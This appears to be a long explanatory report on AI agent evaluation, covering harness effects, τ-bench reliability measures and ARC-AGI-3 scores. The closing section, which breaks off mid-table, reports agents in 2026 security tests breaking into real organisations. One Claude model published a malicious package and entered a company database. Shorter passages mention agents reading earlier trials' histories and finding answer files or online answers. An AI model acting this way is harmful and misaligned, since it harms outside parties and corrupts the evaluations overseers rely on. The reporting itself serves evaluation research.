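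Small differences are hard to distinguish from noise. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes a removal test that ran in one night on two identical machines, with four runs of each version. The researchers still treated any difference below 0.035 as noise. Rajasekaran's runs cost more than $100 each, so running each version four times would be expensive, and a single run would not reveal a change of a few percentage points.

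A part of a harness that one model no longer needs may still help another. *AutoLab* (2026) put four models, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, into a harness designed for short code repairs and gave them long optimisation tasks. The models tended to submit their work too early, so the researchers added a prompt to keep going.

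## Customer-service tests and the measurement of reliability

A single run of an agent, like most of those in Rajasekaran's tests, shows what the agent can do but not how often it will do it. A company that uses an agent for customer service needs to know how often, because the agent may handle the same kind of request thousands of times. τ-bench ("tau-bench"), which the customer-service software company Sierra created in 2024, therefore scores agents on repeated attempts at the same task. Researchers at Princeton have since used it to show that agents' reliability improved much less than their accuracy, though part of the difference comes from the researchers' method of measurement.

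### How τ-bench works

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe the test. The agent works for an airline or an online shop. It has tools for looking up and changing records in a database, and a written policy to follow. A second language model plays the customer, with instructions about who the customer is and what they want. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with the one that correct handling would have produced, and the agent passes only if the two match.

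The simulated customer makes the task harder than answering one complete request, because the agent has to ask for missing details and the customer may push for something the policy forbids. Runs of the same task also vary, because the model playing the customer may word things differently each time.

The best agents of 2024, such as those using GPT-4o, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, according to the original paper's summary, as quoted in Future AGI's *tau bench explained*. A second version, τ²-bench, followed in 2025, and there is now a third. In τ²-bench the customer can take actions too, so the agent may have to guide the customer through a step it can't carry out itself. The 2024 version's repository now has a notice that its tasks are out of date and that corrected ones are in the successor.

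### One flight change with four endings

Suppose a customer has a $240 ticket from New York to Seattle on May 20 and wants to fly after 11:00 on May 21 instead. The only suitable flight costs $310. The policy requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, get explicit confirmation before changing the booking, and charge only the difference in fare. The correct final database therefore lists the customer on the new flight, with one new charge of $70.

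In a good run, the agent checks the customer's identity, looks up the booking, searches for flights, states the price and waits for a yes. It then makes a call such as this:

```
change_flight(booking="R7K2", date="2026-05-21",
              flight="NS418", charge=70)
```

Four runs of this invented task could all end with the same message: "You're booked for May 21, and I've charged you the $70 difference."

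| What happened | Final database | Database grader |
|---|---|---|
| The agent followed the policy | New flight, $70 charge | Pass |
| The payment failed and the agent did not retry | Old flight, no charge | Fail |
| The agent charged the full fare by mistake | New flight, $310 charge | Fail |
| The agent skipped the identity check | New flight, $70 charge | Pass |

A grader that relied on the closing message would pass all four runs. The database grader catches the failed payment and the wrong charge, but it misses the skipped identity check, which does not change the final booking and shows up only in the transcript. In another run, skipping that check could let a stranger change someone's flight.

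A test that only compares databases would also miss the harm a chatbot's message can do when the database is correct. Rabanser and colleagues recount how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. He bought a full-fare ticket to attend a funeral, and the airline then refused the refund because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's answer and ordered it to pay damages.

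### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures summarise repeated attempts. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* and the trials are independent, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and pass^*k* = *p*^*k*.

If an agent succeeds in 75% of trials, its chance of at least one success in three trials (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and its chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3) is 0.75³, or about 42%. Anthropic recommends pass@*k* for tools where one success is enough, for example when a programmer can run several proposed fixes and keep the one that works. A customer gets only one attempt, so pass^*k* is the better measure for customer service.

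A tester doesn't know *p* and has to estimate both measures from a limited number of trials. If *c* of *n* trials succeed, the usual estimates are

pass^*k* ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), and pass@*k* ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. The first estimate is the share of those choices that contain only successes. With six successes in eight trials, there are 56 ways to choose three trials, and 20 of them contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^3 is 36%. Simply cubing 6/8 would give 42%. That method is too high on average, because cubing exaggerates a lucky result more than it reduces an unlucky one.

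A test averages these estimates over many tasks, and two agents with the same average success rate can get very different results.

| Agent | Average success | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves three tasks in four, never solves the other | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Has a 75% chance on every task | 75% | 98% | 42% |

Anthropic writes that by ten trials, pass@*k* approaches 100% while pass^*k* falls to 0%. This is roughly true of the second agent, whose pass^10 is about 6%, but the first agent stays at 75% on both measures. The first agent is easier to deploy because its developers can identify the requests it always fails and send them to a person.

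Future AGI cites a 2024 pass^8 of under 25% on the shop tasks. An agent equally good at every task would need to succeed on 84% of its attempts to reach 25%.

These calculations assume that one trial doesn't affect another. Anthropic found that in some of its tests, Claude gained an advantage by reading the saved history of earlier trials. Several trials can also fail together because the test machine runs out of memory. Each trial therefore needs a fresh environment, or the results will partly measure the test setup.

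### Code, models and people as graders

The database comparison is a grader written in code. Like the linters in OpenAI's project, such graders are cheap to run and consistent, but they can reject good answers in a form their author did not expect. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. One grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. Some tasks were ambiguous, and others involved randomness, so their expected results could not be reproduced exactly. After fixes to the test and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%.

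A language model can grade qualities that are hard to express in code, such as whether the agent explained a refund clearly. But it costs more than code, is less consistent, and may make up a reason for its verdict. Human experts set the standard for both, but they are slow and expensive, get tired, and sometimes disagree.

Anthropic's example of a refund test uses both code and a model to grade the agent. The code checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. It also checks that the transcript includes an identity check, a refund of no more than 100 and a confirmation to the customer, and that it has no more than ten turns. The model judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the result and based its answer on the policy it had looked up.

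Elsewhere, Anthropic advises against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes the test's designer did not foresee. The refund test is consistent with this advice as long as it requires only the steps needed for good service. For example, an agent can look up the policy before or after looking up the order, but must still do the identity check.

A set of refund tests also needs customers whose requests the agent should refuse. Otherwise, an agent that refunds everyone would get a perfect score. Anthropic similarly had to balance its web search tests between questions that needed a search and questions that Claude should answer from memory.

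Developers can check a model grader by having experts grade a sample of transcripts and comparing their verdicts with the grader's. The overall agreement rate can be misleading. If the experts pass 90 of 100 transcripts, a grader that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time but misses all ten failures. Developers should therefore count wrongly passed and wrongly failed transcripts separately. A better grader that catches eight of the ten failures but rejects nine of the 90 good transcripts will have a pass rate of 83%, compared with the experts' 90%.

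Anthropic recommends grading each quality with a separate model call and letting the model answer "Unknown" if it lacks the information to decide. Once the model's grades closely match those of experts, people need to check them only occasionally.

### When the agent finds a better answer than the test

In one τ²-bench task about booking a flight, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, but Anthropic says its solution was better for the customer.

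Such a loophole could arise if a policy forbade flight changes on the cheapest tickets but let any customer pay to upgrade. The test's author would expect the agent to refuse a change, so the correct final database would be unchanged. An agent that upgraded the ticket and then changed the flight would have followed every written rule, but its final database wouldn't match the expected one.

Whether that agent should pass depends on why the airline has the rule. If the rule is meant to make customers pay more for flexibility, the upgrade serves its purpose, but if it is meant to keep those seats filled, the agent has got around it for the customer. A grader can't settle this, but someone who reads the transcript can spot the problem and ask the airline. The test's author can then accept both outcomes or close the gap in the policy.

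Faults in the test itself caused many τ-bench failures. An earlier review found problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26, and every agent's accuracy improved, as did the match between the agents' confidence and their results. As Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains, an agent that solves a task and is rightly sure of it looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

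Scores can also be too high. In December 2025, Princeton researchers removed one agent's results from their *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard after they found test tasks among the worked examples in the agent's prompt.

Anthropic suggests writing a reference solution for every task to prove that the task is solvable and that the graders accept a correct answer. If a strong model fails a task in all 100 of 100 trials, the task is more likely broken than too hard.

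### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, all at Princeton, released the first version of their study, covering 14 models, in February 2026. The version for the ICML conference later that year covers 15, counting GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning separately. They borrowed four concerns from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: whether a system behaves the same way each time, keeps working when conditions change, can predict its own failures, and limits the harm they cause.

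Each model attempted the 26 airline tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test in which an agent browses the web, reads files and runs code to find a short answer. It attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the requests, made some tool calls fail, and changed the format of data and tool definitions. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, checked the transcripts for broken rules.

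The table lists the twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The ranges cover the 15 agents on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard.

| Measure | What it compares | Range |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistency** | | |
| Outcome | Success or failure across the five runs | 0.55–0.87 |
| Choice of actions | How often each kind of action occurs | 0.77–0.90 |
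| Order of actions | The sequence of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| Resources | Cost, time and number of calls | 0.68–0.81 |
| **Robustness** | | |
| Faults | Accuracy with tool faults and without | 0.81–1.00 |
| Environment | Accuracy with changed formats and without | 0.82–1.00 |
| Prompt | Accuracy with reworded requests and without | 0.76–0.96 |
| **Predictability** | | |
| Calibration | Average confidence and actual success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
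| Discrimination | Confidence after successes and after failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| Brier score | Confidence and result, run by run | 0.43–0.84 |
| **Safety** | | |
| Compliance | Runs with and without broken rules | 0.67–0.99 |
| Harm | How serious the violations are | 0.39–0.88 |

Outcome consistency is the average of a score given to each task. The agent attempts each task five times, and if *p̂* is the share of runs that succeed, the task's score is (2*p̂* − 1)². Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because all five results are the same. On the airline tasks, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives this 2024 model an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.76. An agent with 83.1% accuracy has almost the same outcome consistency, 0.77, in Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

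The preprint used a faulty version of this formula that gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results. *New Paper*, a blog post on the preprint by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported scores from 30% to 75%. Those scores came from the faulty formula, so they are not comparable with the dashboard's.

Agents were more consistent in the kinds of actions they took than in their order. Varying the order makes a run harder to audit but may not harm the customer. Rabanser and colleagues accept that some users will want to leave this measure out.

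All three robustness measures divide accuracy under changed conditions by normal accuracy, capped at 1. Rewording the requests lowered accuracy the most. The dashboard's top-ranked agent has an accuracy of 74.6% and scores 0.84 for prompt robustness, so its accuracy on reworded requests would be roughly 63%. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, which imitate hurried typing, with abbreviations, missing words and small mistakes. Some may have lost a detail that the agent needed, which would make the agent look less robust than it is.

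The high scores for handling faults may overstate the agents' ability to handle them. The researchers' program selects 20% of calls for a fault. In the published pseudocode, the program then retries each of these calls itself up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, of cases. If the experiment ran this way, only about 2% of all calls would have returned a fault to the agent, and many short runs would have contained none.

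An agent's confidence can be well calibrated without distinguishing its successes from its failures. An agent that claims 70% confidence after every task and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a supervisor decide which tasks to check. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident after a randomly chosen success than after a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The most accurate agent on the dashboard, with 80.0% accuracy, has a discrimination score of only 0.54. On the airline tasks, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures.

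The Brier score combines both. It is 1 minus the average of (*confidence* − *result*)², where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is 90% sure of a task it fails loses 0.81 on that task, while one that is 30% sure loses 0.09.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the share of runs with a violation by the average severity and subtracting the product from 1. Minor violations have a severity of 0.25, medium ones 0.5 and serious ones 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 6% of runs, with an average severity of 0.53, still scores 0.97. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The safety results depend on GPT-4o's judgments, and the researchers list comparing these with human judgments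 as future work.

### Did reliability really lag behind accuracy?

The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

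The researchers suggest that the airline tasks are easier to do consistently because only a few sequences of tool calls make sense. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead the agent to run a completely different search. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can solve a problem in more ways.

Accuracy and reliability are on different scales, however, which affects how large the gap looks. The dashboard's lowest-ranked agent has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability of 0.69, and its highest-ranked agent has 74.6% and 0.87. Accuracy is 58 points higher for the second agent and reliability only 18 points higher, but reliability started much closer to its maximum. The second agent closes 70% of the first agent's gap to perfect accuracy and 58% of its gap to perfect reliability, so reliability still lags, but by much less than in raw points.

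The weighting of the measures also limits how much the overall score can rise. A third of the score comes from robustness, on which every agent scores at least 0.84. Outcome consistency, probably what most customers would mean by reliability, makes up only a ninth.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that slower progress isn't necessarily slow. If the trend in their preprint continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

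### Whether the measures are independent of accuracy

Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, although the study describes its measures as independent of accuracy. The correlation with accuracy is about 0.93 for predictability, 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness. Some of this could be because newer models are better at everything.

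For predictability, though, part of the relationship comes from the formula. If an agent is always 100% confident, its Brier score equals its accuracy. If it always claims 90% confidence, its calibration score rises from 0.5 to 0.9 as its accuracy rises from 40% to 80%, even though it has become no better at recognizing its mistakes. Many older models were badly overconfident, so their successors may be better calibrated partly because their accuracy is closer to the confidence they claim. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that developers may have trained models to judge their confidence better. The weak progress on discrimination fits the simpler explanation at least as well.

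Accuracy also sets a minimum for outcome consistency. If the average success rate is *a*, the minimum is (2*a* − 1)², because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. At 50% accuracy the minimum is zero, so one can infer almost nothing about consistency from accuracy. At 80% it is 0.36, so agents with the same accuracy can still differ widely in consistency. At 99% it is 0.96, so measuring consistency adds little information.

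Both effects make reliability rise with accuracy, so they can't explain why it rose slowly. They do support one objection to the study, that a sufficiently accurate agent will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true at perfect accuracy, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Two agents that each fail a fifth of the time can still differ greatly in reliability if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably.

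How accurate an agent has to be depends on what happens to its mistakes. If a person reviews everything a coding assistant writes, an occasional odd suggestion does little harm. For agents that act alone where mistakes could do serious harm, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that reliability would remain a separate concern until accuracy reached somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach that level.

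### What the dashboard shows for newer models

In late November 2026, the dashboard still covered the same 15 agents, and the newest model was Gemini 3.5 Flash from May. It had no results for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra or the Claude 5 models, so the finding describes models up to spring 2026. If later models fail far less often on these tasks, their outcome consistency must be higher too, but their discrimination could be as weak as before.

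The study also used one harness for each test, and neither was a commercial one such as Claude Code or Codex. Another harness could change the results, for instance by making the agent check a booking before it writes to the customer.

The GAIA harness also had faults, which the researchers fixed for the final version. An agent could open a file that contained the correct answer, and a folder name identified the test. Agents also found copies of the answers online. Other faults lowered agents' scores, including one that made every task with an Excel file fail.

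Testing for the accuracy that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan have in mind would take far more runs than the study used. If an agent never fails in *n* independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The 130 normal runs on the airline tasks could therefore establish a failure rate below 2.3% at best. Showing that an agent fails less than once in a thousand attempts would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. Those runs would also have to cover the requests that real customers make, which repeating the same 26 tasks can't do.

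## One model, two test setups: GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The Princeton study ran each of its tests in a single harness, so it can't show how much the harness contributed to an agent's score. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games for AI agents, offers better evidence because its organisers run some models in two harnesses. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a harness adapted to its provider's features and 70.3% in the standard one.

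### Games without instructions

In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) presents the games as a test of exploring, inferring goals and planning in unfamiliar surroundings. On each turn, the player receives a list of legal actions and a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The player gets no rules and no stated goal. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player has to work out from its own moves which shapes are guards and how the patrols travel.

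The score depends on whether an agent completes the levels and how many actions it takes. The foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games. Each level's human baseline is the median number of actions among those who completed it. An agent scores 100% only if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. People can solve all the games, but few would get a perfect score. OpenAI estimates from the logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, which anyone can play. ARC Prize verifies models on a separate, semi-private set.

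### What the model can remember between moves

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, describes the two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction when the conversation gets long.

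| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning after a move | Discarded | Kept for later moves |
| Long histories | The oldest messages drop out | Compaction summarises them |
| Interface | The same for every provider | Uses the provider's own features |

The entry on dropped messages comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes the standard harness as of July. The harness removed the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

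Suppose that on its twelfth move an agent clicks a grey block, sees a beam turn, and reasons that grey blocks rotate beams by a quarter turn. In the standard harness, the thirteenth request contains the click and any note the agent wrote, but not the reasoning. If the agent noted only "clicked grey block", it has to work out the rule again. Two hundred moves later, the request may no longer include the click either.

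OpenAI noticed this pattern when its engineers examined runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored a puzzling 7.8% on the semi-private games. They rebuilt the harness with retained reasoning and compaction, both of which OpenAI uses in ChatGPT and Codex. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI says that each setting helped, but the 38.3% reflects both together.

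ARC Prize later measured a larger effect with GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
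| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Reasoning effort hardly affected the score with the adapter. In the standard harness, the score mostly rose with effort, perhaps because a model needs more reasoning when it has to work out the game afresh on every move. The last row is odd because the adapter still added more than 60 points with reasoning effort at "none", when there should be little private reasoning to keep. Compaction may therefore account for much of the gain, unless the model does some hidden reasoning even at that setting.

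The adapter was also cheaper at every effort level. At maximum effort, the whole test cost $17,332 with the adapter and $26,098 with the standard harness. On games the model solved in both harnesses at the same effort level, adapter runs used about half as many tokens.

Other successful entries give the agent a memory in different ways. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition with a system that stores everything the model saw and did and lets the model search this record with code.

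### Which gap is larger

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 outscored GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness. Zvi Mowshowitz put its score at 79% in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), while Faisal's December article lists 81.2%, so its lead was either 8.7 or 10.9 points. Switching harnesses changed GPT-6.2 Astra's score by 29.7 points, about three times as much.

The order of the models also changes. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of verified scores, has Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list doesn't include the harness, but the score is too high for the standard one, so it is presumably an adapter result.

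| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Whether Claude or GPT is better at these games depends on which column is used. With adapters, the three models score almost the same, while in the standard harness the first and last are more than 30 points apart.

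The choice of model can affect scores more than the choice of harness, as a different pair of models shows. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, a gap of 54.9 points. GPT-6 Astra's best scores in the two harnesses differ by 37.2 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for promoting the 99.9% figure when it launched GPT-6. Comparing that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% suggests an improvement of 92 points in two months, but about 37 of those points came from the change of harness.

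The size of the harness effect also depends on the test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of long games in which almost everything the player needs to know comes from earlier moves, so a harness that discards reasoning lowers scores more than usual. On a task that takes two tool calls, a model might score about the same with either harness. GPT-6.2 Astra's gap is smaller than GPT-6 Astra's partly because its adapter score had no room left to rise.

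### Separating the model from the harness

To measure the effect of a harness, a tester has to keep the model, the tasks and the budget fixed and change only the harness. To compare models, the tester does the reverse. Doing both takes the same four measurements as testing whether a new model still needs some part of its harness. With *S*(*m*, *h*) again as the score of model *m* in harness *h*, the useful quantity is

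*I* = [*S*(*A*, *h*₂) − *S*(*A*, *h*₁)] − [*S*(*B*, *h*₂) − *S*(*B*, *h*₁)].

When *I* is zero, the new harness helps both models equally, and the gap between the models is the same in either harness. By Faisal's figures, *I* for GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 is 29.7 − 16.5, or 13.2 points. The effect of the harness therefore depends on the model, and no single number describes it.

A tester also needs repeated trials to know how far luck could move each score. Suppose two models take a pass-or-fail test of 100 independent tasks, and each succeeds about three times in four. The standard error of each score, a measure of its typical chance variation, is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or 4.3 points. The standard error of the difference between the scores is 6.1 points. Luck could then easily produce a gap of 8.7 points, but not one of 29.7. ARC-AGI-3 gives partial credit, and both models play the same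 games, so its margins of error will differ. ARC Prize published one score for each of GPT-6 Astra's settings. With the adapter, high effort beat maximum effort by 1.3 points, which looks like chance.

Researchers have found harness effects in coding too. For *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran the same coding model in different harnesses, or scaffolds. Success and token use both differed substantially, according to *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (Yi and Song, 2027).

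Yi and Song looked for effects that a final score can hide. They compared six harnesses, keeping the task, model, starting record and random seed fixed. For example, one harness passed raw results to the model, another blocked risky commands, and a third removed information to save money. In each harness, they asked the model to describe the state of the task, predict what would happen next, and repeat this for several imagined steps. They call these descriptions the model's beliefs.

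They then measured how far apart the final descriptions from two harnesses were in five respects: the state of the task, the type of failure, the constraints, the numerical forecasts and the recommended next action. Each distance runs from 0 to 1, and the overall divergence is a weighted average. For example, with equal weights, distances of 0.5, 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 1 give a divergence of 0.6. Yi and Song also split the divergence into an "arrival" part, for constraints and actions, and a "growth" part, for the three quantities that can drift as the forecast gets longer. In this example, the arrival part is 0.63 and the growth part is 0.58.

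A failed command shows how the descriptions can differ. In a plain harness the model sees the error and can conclude that the command was wrong, while in a harness that blocks the command first, the model is told only that it may not run it. Yi and Song found substantial divergence on three sets of coding tasks, often where the final success rates did not reveal it. Larger growth divergence was associated with larger differences in what the agents did next, and agents sometimes returned to the same kind of risky action after the harness had blocked it. However, the model executed no new actions while making its forecasts, so the divergence measures what the model writes when asked, which may differ from what guides it in a real run.

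### Custom harnesses and limited machines

Some of the largest reported harness effects come from uncontrolled comparisons. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against past moves and uses it to plan. They report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.33% in the official harness.

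The developers reported this result themselves, and ARC Prize has not verified it. They also reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better of the two scores, while the official run allowed no such reruns. Because the games were public, the developers could also study them while building the harness.

A harness can fit known games too closely. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The harness had supplied a strategy for the first game that didn't work on the second.

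Computing resources are also part of the setup. In ARC Prize's 2026 competition, entries ran without internet access on fixed hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with one graphics card and nine hours. To run its open 176-billion-parameter model alongside several agent sessions, Frieder removed parts of the model, stored much of the rest at three-bit precision, and moved some of the working memory off the graphics card. The agents saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, which remained available when a context window filled up.

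In a contest like this, an agent that generates text faster can try more before the deadline. Frieder credits the score to many choices working together, including extra training for one of the submissions, so the score is weak evidence of how much the harness alone contributed.

Coding tests have a similar problem, since an agent whose code is correct can still fail if the machine runs out of memory. A fair comparison therefore needs the same memory, processors and time limits for every model, and published scores should include these settings.

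### An improvement that a setting could match

A fault in the test setup can also make a change to a model look more effective than it is. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the weights (learned numbers) in the small open model Qwen3.5-0.8B. The smaller model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) attributes the gain to less repetition rather than new mathematical ability. The testers had switched on a long "thinking" mode that is off by default, and the original model repeated itself until it hit the token limit on 93% of the problems. With that mode off and the same token limit, the unedited model scored 44% to 52% in an independent rerun. The edit reduced the repetition to 33.1% of problems, but leaving the mode off would have given the same score. On Gemma 3 270M,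 a model that rarely repeats itself this way, Astra's edits raised the score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

The fault here was in a model setting rather than a harness, but it can be found the same way. Anyone who had read a few of the original outputs would have noticed the same lines repeating up to the limit, which can't be seen from the score of 7.9%.

Transcripts still need interpretation, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains how the organisers do this for the public games. They download the record of every run, write a correct strategy for each game, and have Codex or Claude Code compare the model's reasoning with that strategy. They then look for failures that recur across games. This method is good at finding where an agent went wrong, but a model that has lost its earlier reasoning can look much like one that never understood the game. OpenAI's engineers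 thought at first that GPT-5.6 Sol "didn't appear too bright". They found the cause by checking what the harness had sent the model before each move, and confirmed it by changing the settings and running the games again.

### Small tests of single behaviours

Developers may not be able to tell why a benchmark score fell by a few points. Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman therefore argue for small tests that each check one observable action. One test might check that an agent asks a question when a request is vague, and another that it runs the validator after changing a build file.

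The example test asks an agent for the weather in Mountain View, California. The agent passes if its tool calls include a web search, whatever it answers. An agent that guesses "sunny" without searching fails even if it is right. But an agent can also search, misread the result and still pass, so Mullen and Gunderman recommend keeping end-to-end benchmarks as well.

They advise starting from a recent mistake. For example, if an agent declared a task finished without running the tests, the developer writes a check that the agent ran them. For complex tasks, they agree with Anthropic that a test should judge the outcome, not whether the agent followed a fixed sequence of calls.

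Mullen and Gunderman also warn against blocking a code change because of one failed run. If an agent passes each of 20 independent checks 90% of the time, at least one check will fail in 88% of complete runs (1 − 0.9²⁰), even though nothing has changed. They prefer to run the checks in batches and watch the pass rates over time.

A small test could have exposed the memory problem in ARC-AGI-3. The tester would let an agent discover a rule early in a game, have it make enough moves to fill the context window, and then check whether it still used the rule.

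### The model alone or the whole system

ARC Prize designed its standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, with as little human help as possible. A custom harness can contain its developers' own solutions, as in the Duke test, and the score then partly measures the developers' problem-solving. ARC Prize also believes an artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only the notes it decides to keep.

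OpenAI replies that a test never measures a model by itself. Its models are trained to rely on their earlier reasoning, which remains available in ChatGPT and Codex, so a harness that discards it tests them under conditions few users of those products will encounter. Testing models through an identical interface may not be neutral either. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked some features. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but anyone can test its explanation by switching the two settings on and off.

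The Provider Adapter supplies memory but no strategy for any game, so the objection to hand-built harnesses doesn't apply well to it. A better objection is that outsiders can't read the private reasoning it preserves, and each company's features differ, so comparing adapter scores means comparing whole products. Customers choosing between products need that comparison, but a researcher who wants to know how well a model manages its own notes learns more from the standard score.

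Since September, ARC Prize's policy has been to report both scores and label the harness. Developers who build their own agents may not get results close to either score. OpenAI tells them to use its newer Responses interface, retain reasoning and turn on compaction. An agent built without those settings may forget its earlier reasoning, much as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the games.

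## Agents that acted on real systems without permission in 2026

Faults in the setup of security tests, where agents practise breaking into computers, let agents reach real organisations. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September 2026. Meta and Google confirmed similar ones. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. OpenAI's test agents compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal while researching medical spending.

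### Four exercises with an open internet connection

The Claude incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the internet connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking because the tests were meant to measure the models' full ability.

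| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What happened to outsiders | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The agent took the real internet for part of the exercise | It published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
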